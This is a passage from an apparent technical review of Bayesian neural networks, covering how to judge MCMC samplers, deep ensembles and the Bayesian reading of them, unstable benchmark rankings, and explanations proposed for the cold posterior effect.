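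Weights that fail convergence diagnostics need not matter, because swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ equivalent weight settings, and a user loses nothing if a chain visits only one of them. This is the main reason to judge a sampler by its predictions, which are also what the user wants. Later work on samplers often does the same. *Improved Analysis for Hessian-free High-resolution Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026), for example, compares distributions of predicted probabilities because swapping hidden units does not change them.

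Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the 2021 paper, explained in the Stan discussion that randomly shuffling the hidden units between iterations could make the weights pass the check. The shuffle would be a valid move for the sampler, but it would not improve any prediction. He also concluded that swapped units were not the only obstacle, because some predictions had failed the check too. He doubted that anyone, "including us", had yet drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network.

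A more basic objection is that chains can agree about predictions and still misrepresent the posterior. The posterior probability of a function is the total probability of all the weights that produce it, and simple functions may occupy far larger regions of weight space than complicated ones. To average functions correctly, a chain must spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and $\hat R$ on predictions cannot show that it does. All three chains could produce the same range of predictions while spending too much time in small regions, where the functions tend to generalise badly.

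In the model with two peaks, chains can agree on familiar inputs even though each has missed half the posterior. If one chain starts near 1 and another near −1, $\hat R$ for the weight $w$ is in the hundreds. At the familiar input (1, 0), however, both chains predict $w^2$, which is close to 1 at either peak, so $\hat R$ for the prediction is 1. A test set of familiar inputs would therefore not reveal the problem, although the chains make opposite predictions at the novel input (0, 1). If both chains happened to start on the same side, every check would pass, including $\hat R$ for the weight.

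It is less plausible that the chains jumped quickly between regions and spent too long in the small ones, because the acceptance rule makes a chain that moves freely between two regions settle into the right proportions. The danger is that the chains never reached some regions, or left them only once, during the discarded iterations. Three chains are too few to find such regions reliably. Even if each chain's chance of landing in a region equalled that region's share of the posterior, all three would miss a region with a 30% share about a third of the time.

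Some critics have used this objection to explain why the sampled networks generalise worse than ordinarily trained ones, but the paper's poor results for HMC were on corrupted images, and the prior offers another explanation for those. On familiar test images, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy and SGD 83.4%. The study also found no need for a cold posterior, a conclusion that would be less secure if the chains had missed important regions.

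On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, independent chains agreed with each other more than any method that used less compute agreed with them. The 2021 samples are therefore the best available reference for what this network's posterior predicts on such images. They are weaker evidence about novel inputs, because functions that agree on the test set can differ elsewhere.

### Starting from trained networks

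Since 2021, researchers have tried to reach more of the posterior by running many short chains instead of a few very long ones. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) ran up to 12 chains on small regression networks with at most seven layers and 64 units per layer. They mostly used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that sets trajectory lengths and step sizes automatically. Plain HMC with fixed settings beat a simple linear regression in only 1% of their experiments, which suggests that the 2021 result needed a lot of tuning.

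Sommer and colleagues found that the obstacles between peaks vary by layer. In a seven-layer network, the first layer's weights gathered around separate peaks, and the chains stayed where they had started. In the middle layers the peaks merged and the chains moved freely, while in the last layer the weights concentrated again. They suggest that the middle layers have more freedom because their units can exchange roles, while the first and last layers are tied to the inputs and outputs. If so, a sampler may need to cover only the few distinct arrangements of the early layers rather than an astronomical number of peaks.

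This uneven movement makes $\hat R$ harder to interpret. The diagnostic divides by the variance within a chain, which is large in the middle layers, so an average over all weights can look acceptable while the first layer is stuck. Sommer and colleagues also argue that chains need not all make the same predictions. Their well-calibrated networks differed substantially between chains. Intervals were too narrow with few chains and samples, but came close to their stated coverage as both increased. Separate peaks of the posterior therefore made different predictions in these networks, and a Gaussian around a single solution would have left out part of the uncertainty.

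Many chains with random starts got stuck almost immediately, especially in ReLU networks. The remedy was to start each chain from a separate network trained in the ordinary way. With 1,000 samples per chain, this gave a better average log-likelihood than the deep ensemble on all six data sets, for example 0.58 against 0.19 for predictions of aerofoil noise. With fewer samples, it was not always reliable. On concrete strength, the typical error was 0.70 with 100 samples per chain and 0.31 with 1,000, compared with 0.32 for the ensemble.

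This remedy loosens the samples' connection to the posterior. The method merges the samples from all chains with equal weight, regardless of how much of the posterior each chain's region holds. If the chains cannot move between regions, the share of samples from each region depends on where ordinary training happened to end. *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks* therefore analyses the output of such samplers as an approximate posterior in its own right.

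### Microcanonical samplers

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, kept the trained starting points but replaced NUTS with a faster sampler. The sampler's particle moves at a constant speed. The gradient turns it towards more probable weights, and a little random noise changes its direction so that it does not keep retracing the same path.

The method's larger change is to omit the accept-or-reject test. The error in the total energy grows with the number of weights, and the acceptance probability falls exponentially as that error grows, so standard HMC has to take smaller steps in larger networks. Without the test, the sampler can take larger steps but no longer targets the exact posterior. The method monitors how much the energy fluctuates and adjusts the step size until the resulting bias should be small compared with the error from having few samples.

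Each chain uses 60,000 steps and 120,000 gradient evaluations. NUTS used about 1.1 million evaluations in the same tests, and the 2021 experiment used about 20 million per chain. On the largest regression data set, on protein structure, sampling took 19.5 minutes instead of 153, plus 12 minutes to train the ensemble. On the smallest data set, it saved no time. The predictions were at least as good as those from NUTS on all six data sets.

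The speed made larger networks practical, from 850 weights to 106,190. On photographs of clothing, sampling with a convolutional network of 61,706 weights reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the deep ensemble. On film reviews, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy, though sampling improved the log-likelihood from −0.562 to −0.481 for one of three networks.

These chains still needed the full data set at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* by using mini-batch noise in place of the random noise that the sampler would otherwise add. They proved that this does no harm in the limit of small steps if the noise is equally strong in every direction. But real mini-batch noise is uneven, which they proved shifts the samples away from the posterior.

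A test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian, whose exact answer is known, measured the shift as the squared error in the second moments relative to their natural spread. The error was 0.003 when the gradient noise was even across the weights and 0.245 when it was uneven. Rescaling each weight by the estimated strength of its gradient noise lowered the second figure to 0.038. This removes most of the bias, but the remaining error is still a few hundred times the full-data sampler's 0.0001.

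In small regression networks, the repaired sampler came close to the full-data version when both made the same number of passes over the data. Its average log-likelihood was 0.63 against 0.67 on aerofoil noise, and 2.02 against 2.20 on the energy use of buildings. Large networks needed a further safeguard, which rejects every step whose energy error exceeds a cut-off. This resembles HMC's third step, but the rejections are deterministic and the cut-off adapts to recent errors, so the safeguard does not restore exactness.

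With these changes, the sampler ran on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, a vision transformer with 22 million and a small language model with 10.8 million. The ResNet-18 reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble, but a cyclical version of SGLD did equally well. On the vision transformer, the sampler improved average log-likelihood from the ensemble's −0.99 to −0.77 but raised accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.3%. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains, as it does in every mini-batch sampler. They compared the methods on these networks only by predictive scores, because no near-exact posterior exists for networks this large.

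## Deep ensembles and benchmark comparisons

A deep ensemble reaches several peaks of the posterior by training the same network several times from different random starts, then averages the predictions. This can help with the model that predicts $w^2 x_1 + w x_2$, whose posterior has equal peaks near $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. Each training run is equally likely to end near either peak, so five runs have only a 1 in 16 chance of all ending near the same one. At the novel input (0, 1), the variance of the five predictions is about 0.8 on average, compared with about 1 under the exact posterior and 0.0025 under the Laplace approximation.

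Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The recipe has three steps:

1. Build a network that outputs a full distribution (class probabilities, or a mean and a variance in regression), and train it with a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The negative log-likelihood is one such loss.
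2. Repeat the training $M$ times, each time with new starting weights and a new order of the data. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Average the $M$ predicted distributions with equal weight.

In regression, the variance of this average splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts in the usual way.

Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse, probably because each network is then trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples. They therefore trained every member on the full dataset, so the members differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data.

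In early tests on ten regression data sets, the ensemble had a better log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout on eight, but its typical error was larger on eight of the ten. On the energy use of buildings, for example, its negative log-likelihood was better (1.38 against 1.99 for dropout), but its typical error was worse (2.09 against 1.66). The better score there must have come from the predicted variances. Dropout used one noise level for every input, while the ensemble members predicted a separate one for each, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of disagreement between members.

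On ImageNet, going from one network to five lowered the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.959 to 0.809. Adding five more lowered them only to 18.7% and 0.789. Ensembles trained on handwritten digits also made less confident predictions on images of letters as they grew, while dropout still produced highly confident predictions for some letters.

Deep ensembles need almost no tuning, and their members can train in parallel. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) notes that most follow-up work has tried to reduce the computation ensembles require rather than improve their performance. Gillis and Trappenberg still called them the gold standard in 2026.

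### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described their method as non-Bayesian. A Bayesian model average assumes that one setting of the weights is right and averages only because nobody knows which. They argued that an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which can help when no single setting is right.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) disagreed in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. Some ensembles enlarge the set of available functions, but a deep ensemble trains the same architecture several times on the same data set. As data accumulate and the posterior narrows to a single solution, the ensemble's members should converge on that solution too.

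Wilson and Izmailov's positive argument starts from the model average, which is an integral over weights. When an integral must be estimated from few evaluations, they should go where they change the answer most. A second setting of the weights adds almost nothing if it gives nearly the same function as the first, so five networks at five different peaks of the posterior may serve better than many samples around one. In a one-dimensional regression, Wilson and Izmailov compared 50 separately trained networks with a reference built from 200 HMC chains. The ensemble's uncertainty between the clusters of data was similar to the reference's, and the ensemble came closer to the reference as they added networks. Mean-field inference was overconfident there, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's predictions were also closer to HMC's than mean-field inference's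 were.

However, deep ensembles are not guaranteed to weight each peak of the posterior by its probability. Suppose one peak holds 90% of the posterior probability and predicts 1, the other holds 10% and predicts −1, and half of all random starts lead to each. The Bayesian model average is 0.8, but the ensemble's average tends to 0 as members are added.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, raised a different objection, which is that nothing stops the members from converging to the same function. Ordinary training pushes every member uphill on the posterior density, and a sampler would also need something to keep them spread out. They add a force that pushes members apart:

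$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right).$$

The kernel $k$ is large when two members are close together. The fraction estimates the gradient of the members' log density, so the two terms cancel when the members are distributed like the posterior. The estimate becomes exact only as the number of members goes to infinity, but practical ensembles have five or ten.

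The regression with two weights makes the objection concrete. Its training inputs are all (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so the data determine only the sum of the weights. With weight decay the loss has a single minimum, and every member ends there. Without weight decay, training never changes the difference between the weights, which keeps its random starting value:

| Method | Variance at (1, 1), familiar | Variance at (1, −1), novel |
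|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.095 | 2 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble without it, starting variance 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble without it, starting variance 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

The starting distribution acts here as a prior, although practitioners choose it to make training stable, not to express a belief. Weight decay does not remove all the disagreement between ensemble members, because neural networks have many minima. Dependence on the starting distribution may still explain why ordinary ensembles failed to show uncertainty between clusters in D'Angelo and Fortuin's toy regression, when Wilson and Izmailov's ensemble had shown it.

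Pushing weights apart did not fix that regression either, since different weights can give the same function. Pushing apart the members' predictions on batches of training data did, and came close to HMC. On images the benefit was less clear. The table gives the AUROC for novel inputs, with the best of three versions of the repulsion between functions in each row:

| Trained on, tested against | Score | Ordinary ensemble | Repulsion between functions |
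|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | Entropy of the average | 0.958 | 0.971 |
| Clothing, digits | Disagreement | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Entropy of the average | 0.843 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Disagreement | 0.736 | 0.758 |

On CIFAR-10, repulsion made disagreement a better detector but entropy a worse one. The ordinary ensemble's entropy was the best detector. Repulsion also lowered accuracy from 85.6% to about 84.9%.

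Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reach the opposite verdict by letting the data choose the prior, a procedure known as empirical Bayes. It picks the prior $\pi$ under which the observed data are most probable. For any prior,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi}\big[p(D \mid w)\big] \le \max_w p(D \mid w),$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest value. A prior reaches the maximum exactly when it puts all its probability on weights that fit the data best. If every ensemble member is such a best fit, equal probability on the $M$ members is an optimal prior. All members then have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. The posterior equals the prior, and the ensemble's average is the exact model average.

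The proof is correct given its assumptions, but it establishes very little about uncertainty. A prior that puts all its probability on one best-fitting network is just as optimal, so by this criterion a single network is as Bayesian as an ensemble, even though it has no epistemic uncertainty. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not determine which optimal prior gives the best uncertainty, and that such priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial. The calibration guarantee for exact Bayesian prediction also requires that the true weights come from the prior, which is hard to defend when the prior consists of five points found by training on the data.

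The answer mainly affects how to interpret the ensembles' success. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* cited that success as strong motivation for a Bayesian approach, arguing that ensembles approximate the model average better than the methods they beat. This argument holds only for a posterior with a fixed prior, and even then the evidence is that ensembles resembled the posterior in particular experiments, which doesn't guarantee that they will in others. The answer also affects what to try next. If ensembles approximate the model average well, adding members or sampling around each one should help, but if the members become too similar, training them jointly is the better option.

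### What the disagreement measures

An ensemble can improve uncertainty scores just by being more accurate. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compared ensembles with single larger networks of the same accuracy and found that the larger networks matched their uncertainty scores. A single network has no members to disagree, so disagreement is not needed to produce those scores. Disagreement could still be useful as a separate warning signal, but the CIFAR-10 results above are not encouraging. Grefsrud and colleagues also found that a neural ensemble, like other methods they tested, did not consistently signal a lack of evidence on novel inputs.

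*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) questions whether variance among ensemble members measures uncertainty. It studies models with random fixed features and trained output weights, with more features than observations. An infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and the variance among members reflects how extra width would change the predictions rather than uncertainty in any conventional sense.

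The size of the disagreement among ensemble members depends on the width of the network, even when the data are the same. If the features are Gaussian and each member is the smallest-weight solution that fits $N$ observations exactly, the variance among members is proportional to $1/(D - N - 1)$, where $D$ is the number of features. With 100 observations, increasing $D$ from 201 to 1,101 cuts the variance tenfold at every input. The ranking of inputs stays the same in this special case.

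### Comparisons under distribution shift

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. In one test, networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified test images altered by 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. Ensembles consistently outperformed the other methods as the shift grew.

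Wilson and Izmailov pointed out that the Bayesian methods in that study each explored only the area around a single solution. They repeated the CIFAR-10 test with MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG Gaussian around each ensemble member and draws 20 networks from each. On heavily blurred images, it had a much better log-likelihood than an ordinary ensemble with the same training time, though prediction required about 20 times as much computation. A variant that kept only the centre of each Gaussian also did better than the ordinary ensemble, with no extra computation.

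In *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), Seligmann and colleagues tested combinations of several single-peak approximations on tasks from WILDS, a collection of data sets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. They used several architectures, including large pretrained ones, and reported a signed calibration error, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. The ordinary error is 0.1 both for a network that is 90% confident and 80% accurate and for one that is 80% confident and 90% accurate, but only the first is likely to mislead a user into trusting a wrong answer. Combining the approximations generally improved accuracy and calibration, except when they fine-tuned large language models, where ensembles did poorly.

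*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian networks across several data sets, architectures and Bayesian approximations. Once the ensembles were large enough, the Bayesian ones did worse than the ordinary ones on familiar data, though they did better on novel inputs.

These studies all score predictions against outcomes, and none measures how close a method comes to the posterior. A method can score well because its members are accurate, because its errors happen to cancel, or because it departs from a posterior that itself predicts poorly. The HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues are an example of the last case. They did badly on corrupted images, so a benchmark like the 2019 one would give a low rank to the method closest to the posterior. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants good predictions, but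 it means that an ensemble's win on such a benchmark doesn't support premise 1, nor does a Bayesian method's loss undermine it.

### Rankings that change with the data

Two papers from April 2026 ask whether benchmark rankings are stable in the first place. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression data sets. For each training size from 30 to 500, they drew 50 random training sets and trained every method from scratch on each. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a predicted distribution and the actual outcome. Lower is better. A statistical model of the 50 scores then gave the probability that dropout has a better expected score than a deep ensemble:

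| Data set | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.945 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

At the 95% level, dropout does better than the ensemble in 11 of the 22 cases and worse in four, while the other seven are undecided. On two of the five data sets, the better method changes with training size.

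A single run of each method can rank two methods wrongly even when it is certain which is better on average. With 50 synthetic examples, dropout's average score was 0.192 and the ensemble's was 0.206 (lower is better), but each varied by 0.015 or more between runs. If each method were run once more, dropout would come out ahead only 72% of the time. Each run used a new training set as well as a new seed, so the 72% does not isolate the effect of the seed.

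The set-up probably put the ensembles at a disadvantage. Ordinary single networks, trained for 500 epochs on very little data, became so overconfident that their 90% intervals often contained almost no outcomes. Averaging five such networks leaves much of that overconfidence in place. On the synthetic data with 500 examples, the ensemble's 90% intervals contained 56% of outcomes, while dropout's contained 84%.

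In the second paper, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured how far one run's CRPS typically falls from the average of 50 runs. They used six regression data sets and up to 2,000 training examples. The table gives the typical error at each method's worst training size:

| Data set | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 28.7% | 9.7% |
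| Seoul bicycle rentals | 91.4% | 16.7% |
| Tetouan electricity use | 80.3% | 18.1% |

On the robot-arm data, the ensemble's average score worsened from 0.47 with 200 examples to 0.53 with 500, then improved to 0.23 with 1,000.

Zhan and colleagues attribute much of this to the regression loss. The gradient that corrects a predicted mean $\mu$ is $-(y - \mu)/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance, so a network that predicts a large variance for a badly fitted point almost stops correcting the mean there. A modified loss that weakens this effect removed the irregularity in single networks on all three data sets where they tried it. The irregularity never appeared on four classification data sets. They say dropout avoids the problem because it has no learned variance output. But according to their implementation details, every method has such an output, so dropout's resistance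 to overfitting may be the better explanation.

These findings do not overturn the large comparisons under shift, which mostly concern classification and use thousands of training examples or more. They cast more doubt on the small regression benchmarks, including the one that helped establish deep ensembles. Four of that benchmark's ten data sets also appear in *Unstable Rankings*, and the two studies broadly agree on three of them. Ensembles lead on yacht resistance and, with enough data, on energy use, while neither method clearly leads on concrete strength. On the robot-arm data, the 2016 study put the ensemble ahead, but the 2026 study put dropout ahead at every training-set size up to 500. The 2016 study trained on several thousand examples, and in *A Tale of Two Variances* the two methods already scored the same, 0.19, with 2,000.

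## The cold posterior effect

Approximating the posterior accurately is worthwhile only if the exact posterior predicts well, which depends on premise 2, a reasonable prior and likelihood. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) gave reasons to doubt that the exact posterior predicts well. Their networks predicted better after they artificially narrowed the posterior, as if the training set contained many copies of each example. Researchers still disagree about the causes of this cold posterior effect.

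### Cold and tempered posteriors

The name comes from physics, where a system at temperature $T$ is in a state of energy $U$ with probability proportional to $e^{-U/T}$. Here the energy $U(w)$ is the regularised training loss, the same landscape that HMC explores. The posterior at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto e^{-U(w)/T} = \big[p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 the posterior is cold, and its probability gathers around the weights with the lowest loss until, as $T$ approaches zero, only the MAP solution is left. Above 1 it is warm. A tempered posterior, by contrast, sharpens the likelihood and leaves the prior alone:

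$$p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w).$$

Variational methods that multiply the KL term by $T$ aim at this second distribution.

For a Gaussian, the effect of cooling is easy to work out. The logarithm of its density is $-(w-m)^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant, and dividing by $T$ gives $-(w-m)^2/(2Ts^2)$. The mean stays at $m$ and the variance becomes $Ts^2$. With many weights, $T$ multiplies the whole covariance matrix in the same way. Take the model with one weight, prior and noise variances of 1, and ten observations at $x = 1$ that average 2:

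| Posterior | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.82 | 0.091 |
| Cold, $T = 0.1$ | 1.82 | 0.0091 |
| Tempered, $T = 0.1$ | 1.98 | 0.0099 |

Tempering moves the mean towards 2 because it counts the data ten times and the prior once. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, notes that cold and tempered posteriors are interchangeable if the prior is Gaussian and its variance can be changed. A cold posterior with prior variance $v$ is the tempered posterior with prior variance $Tv$. Studies that search over many prior variances can therefore treat them as one phenomenon.

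### Why the ordinary posterior should predict best

If the prior and the likelihood are right, the model average at $T = 1$ is the correct probability of each outcome given the data. A forecast's expected log-likelihood is highest when it equals the correct probability, so no other temperature can do better on average.

In the tumour example, the two settings of the weights had posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the model average gave a 0.7 probability of a tumour. At $T = 1/2$, the posterior probabilities become 4/5 and 1/5, and the predicted probability of a tumour rises to 0.78. If the model is right, 70% of such images show a tumour, so the expected log-likelihood falls from −0.611 to −0.628.

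The guarantee is an average over problems, so a temperature slightly below 1 may do better on a single data set by luck. But if cooling gives a large benefit across many networks, then the computed posterior, the prior or the likelihood is wrong. Cooling to $T = 0.1$ changes the likelihood as if every training example had been observed ten times.

### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues studied a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and another network trained on IMDB film reviews. They used a mini-batch sampler with momentum, and for the photographs they averaged 27 networks collected over 1,500 passes through the data. At $T = 1$ this Bayesian average reached an accuracy of 88.2%, lower than the 92.2% reached by a single network trained with SGD.

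Cooling the posterior reversed the result. Accuracy and log-likelihood improved markedly below $T = 0.1$, and the averaged networks still beat the single network at $T = 0.0001$. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also lowered the expected calibration error on both tasks.

Earlier papers already contained signs of the effect. Wenzel and colleagues listed four that had sampled at temperatures well below 1, one of them because of a programming mistake, and several variational papers that had multiplied the KL term by factors between 0.00001 and 1/2. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T = 1$. They therefore questioned the field's goal of approximating the posterior more accurately, which is of little use if the posterior itself is poor.

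That challenge holds only if their sampler was accurate, which they checked in several ways. On small networks, with data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both predicted best at $T = 1$, as theory requires. On CIFAR-10, changing the batch size from 32 to 256 did not remove the effect. The limited number of samples did not explain it either, since extrapolating to infinitely many networks at $T = 1$ improved the cross-entropy (the average negative log-likelihood on test data) only from 0.358 to 0.341, still worse than the colder posteriors.

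These checks are more convincing for the photographs than for the film reviews. At $T = 1$, the film-review network reached 82% accuracy with all the sampler's refinements. Without the refinement that rescales the steps for each layer, it reached only 51%, about the same as guessing. Because the result depends so heavily on the sampler, it is weak evidence about the posterior.

### Data augmentation

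The near-exact HMC samples from 2021 seemed to contradict all this, because at $T = 1$ they beat both SGD and a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. The two studies differed in one obvious respect. Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the photographs, while the HMC experiment used the originals only. For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues reran the 2020 code with and without augmentation, using both batch normalisation and a replacement that treats each image separately:

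| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T = 1$ | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ | Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ | Cross-entropy, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raises accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowers it by two to three points without it. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test and called the result slightly inconclusive. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, they measured 87.8% accuracy at $T = 0.02$ and 87.1% at $T = 1$, and cross-entropy was almost the same at both temperatures.

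Augmentation causes trouble because it replaces the likelihood with a function that is not a valid likelihood. Training on random copies averages the logarithm of the label's probability over the copies, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. If two copies of a photograph get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for "cat", and so 0.1 and 0.6 for "dog", the geometric means are 0.60 and 0.24, which add up to 0.84 instead of 1. The copies also carry some information that the original lacks, but together they count as a single example. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the posterior should therefore be narrower, which would justify some cooling. It is hard to say how much, because copies of one photograph are far from independent.

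Augmentation clearly triggers the effect on CIFAR-10, but the improper likelihood in the example above can't be the only reason it does. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, reports that Nabarro and colleagues (2022) built augmentation into a proper likelihood and still found the effect.

The 2020 study did not use augmentation on the film reviews, so augmentation cannot explain the effect there. Izmailov and colleagues could not confirm the effect on this dataset. They reached 85.5% accuracy at $T = 1$ with the default settings of the 2020 code, compared with the 81% the study reported. They also ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, though colder posteriors had a slightly lower calibration error. They ran only one short chain of 40 samples at each temperature. Still, given how sensitive the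 original sampler was, the 2020 film-review result is probably an artefact of sampling.

### Curated labels

Aitchison looked for the cause in how researchers assemble benchmark data sets. CIFAR-10's labellers had instructions to leave out doubtful images, and ImageNet required several labellers to agree. In his simplified model, $S$ labellers label every image independently, and an image enters the data set only if they all agree.

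Suppose each of three labellers would call an image a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog with probability 0.2. All three say "cat" with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and all three say "dog" with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$. In the remaining 48% of cases they disagree and the image is left out of the data set. Each label in the data set therefore stands for three agreeing observations, and the correct likelihood contains $p^3$ where a standard network uses $p$. Raising the likelihood to the third power is the same as tempering with $T = 1/3$.

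The match is not exact, because standard training omits the discarded images, which are also evidence. In simulations with known probabilities, Aitchison found that $T = 1$ was best if the likelihood described the curation correctly. When he trained and tested in the usual way on unanimous images only, the best temperature fell roughly in proportion to $1/S$.

He then tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 labels each. He compared a random set of 12,500 images with a curated set of the 12,500 on which the labellers agreed most, using 2,500 from each for training. Cooling changed the test error and log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the curated images and by only about 20% on the random ones. Adding noise to the labels weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

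Another of his experiments is less decisive than it looks. Training on CIFAR-10 images with one label each produced a strong effect, and training with about 50 human labels per image almost removed it. But if 50 people agree on an image, their labels contribute $p^{50}$ to the likelihood, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label, and a single label contributes the same amount at $T = 1/50$. The same result would therefore be expected if the data deserved more weight for any reason.

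Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, controlled the curation directly. They trained a network to act as the labeller, drew several labels for each image from its predicted probabilities, and kept only the images whose labels all agreed. The cold posterior effect appeared only when they curated the test set as well as the training set.

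The example with three labellers suggests why. Among images like that one, 98.5% (0.512/0.520) of those that survive curation carry the label "cat". A network that correctly assigns a probability of 0.8 to a single labeller choosing "cat" is therefore much too cautious on a curated test set, and a colder posterior can score better by being more confident. The same confidence would be a mistake on the ambiguous images that a system receives in use. In Aitchison's simulations, too, the best temperature stayed near 1 when the test set included the images without consensus.

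Real curation seems to be milder than the curation in this model. Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on the full CIFAR-10 and house-number data sets without augmentation, although people had curated both.

### Too much assumed noise

Curated labels are one case of a broader mismatch, in which the model assumes more noise in the outcomes than the data contain. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) shows that ordinary priors over weights can imply surprisingly high aleatoric uncertainty in classification, and that tempering usually reduces it. Noci and colleagues point out that the same study produced a cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression by overestimating the noise. The posterior has an exact formula in that setting, so inaccurate inference is not necessary for the effect.

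The mechanism is clearest in regression. A Gaussian likelihood with noise variance $\sigma^2$, raised to the power $1/T$, is proportional to one with noise variance $T\sigma^2$. If the model assumes a variance of 1 and the real noise has a variance of 0.1, tempering at $T = 0.1$ gives exactly the posterior the correct model would give. The last row of the first table is then correct, and the ordinary posterior overstates the variance about ninefold.

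A classifier has no separate noise setting to correct. Its assumed level of label noise depends on how confident the plausible functions are. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) changed the likelihood to represent label noise explicitly. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), this change weakened the cold posterior effect but did not eliminate it, and the effect still had no complete explanation.

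### A poor prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior more than any other cause of the cold posterior effect. When they drew weights for the ResNet-20 from a standard Gaussian, a typical draw put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is an unrealistic assumption about photographs. But changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the effect.

Noci and colleagues tested the prior by varying the amount of data. The log-likelihood is a sum over $n$ examples and the log-prior enters only once, so the prior matters more when $n$ is small. They trained on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 house-number images, without augmentation and with the same number of sampler steps. The full data set had shown no cold posterior effect, but the subsets did, and the effect was stronger in the smaller ones. A simulation with two clusters of points gave the same pattern.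 A straight line separates the clusters best, but a small network's boundaries were more complicated at $T = 1$ than at $T = 0.01$.

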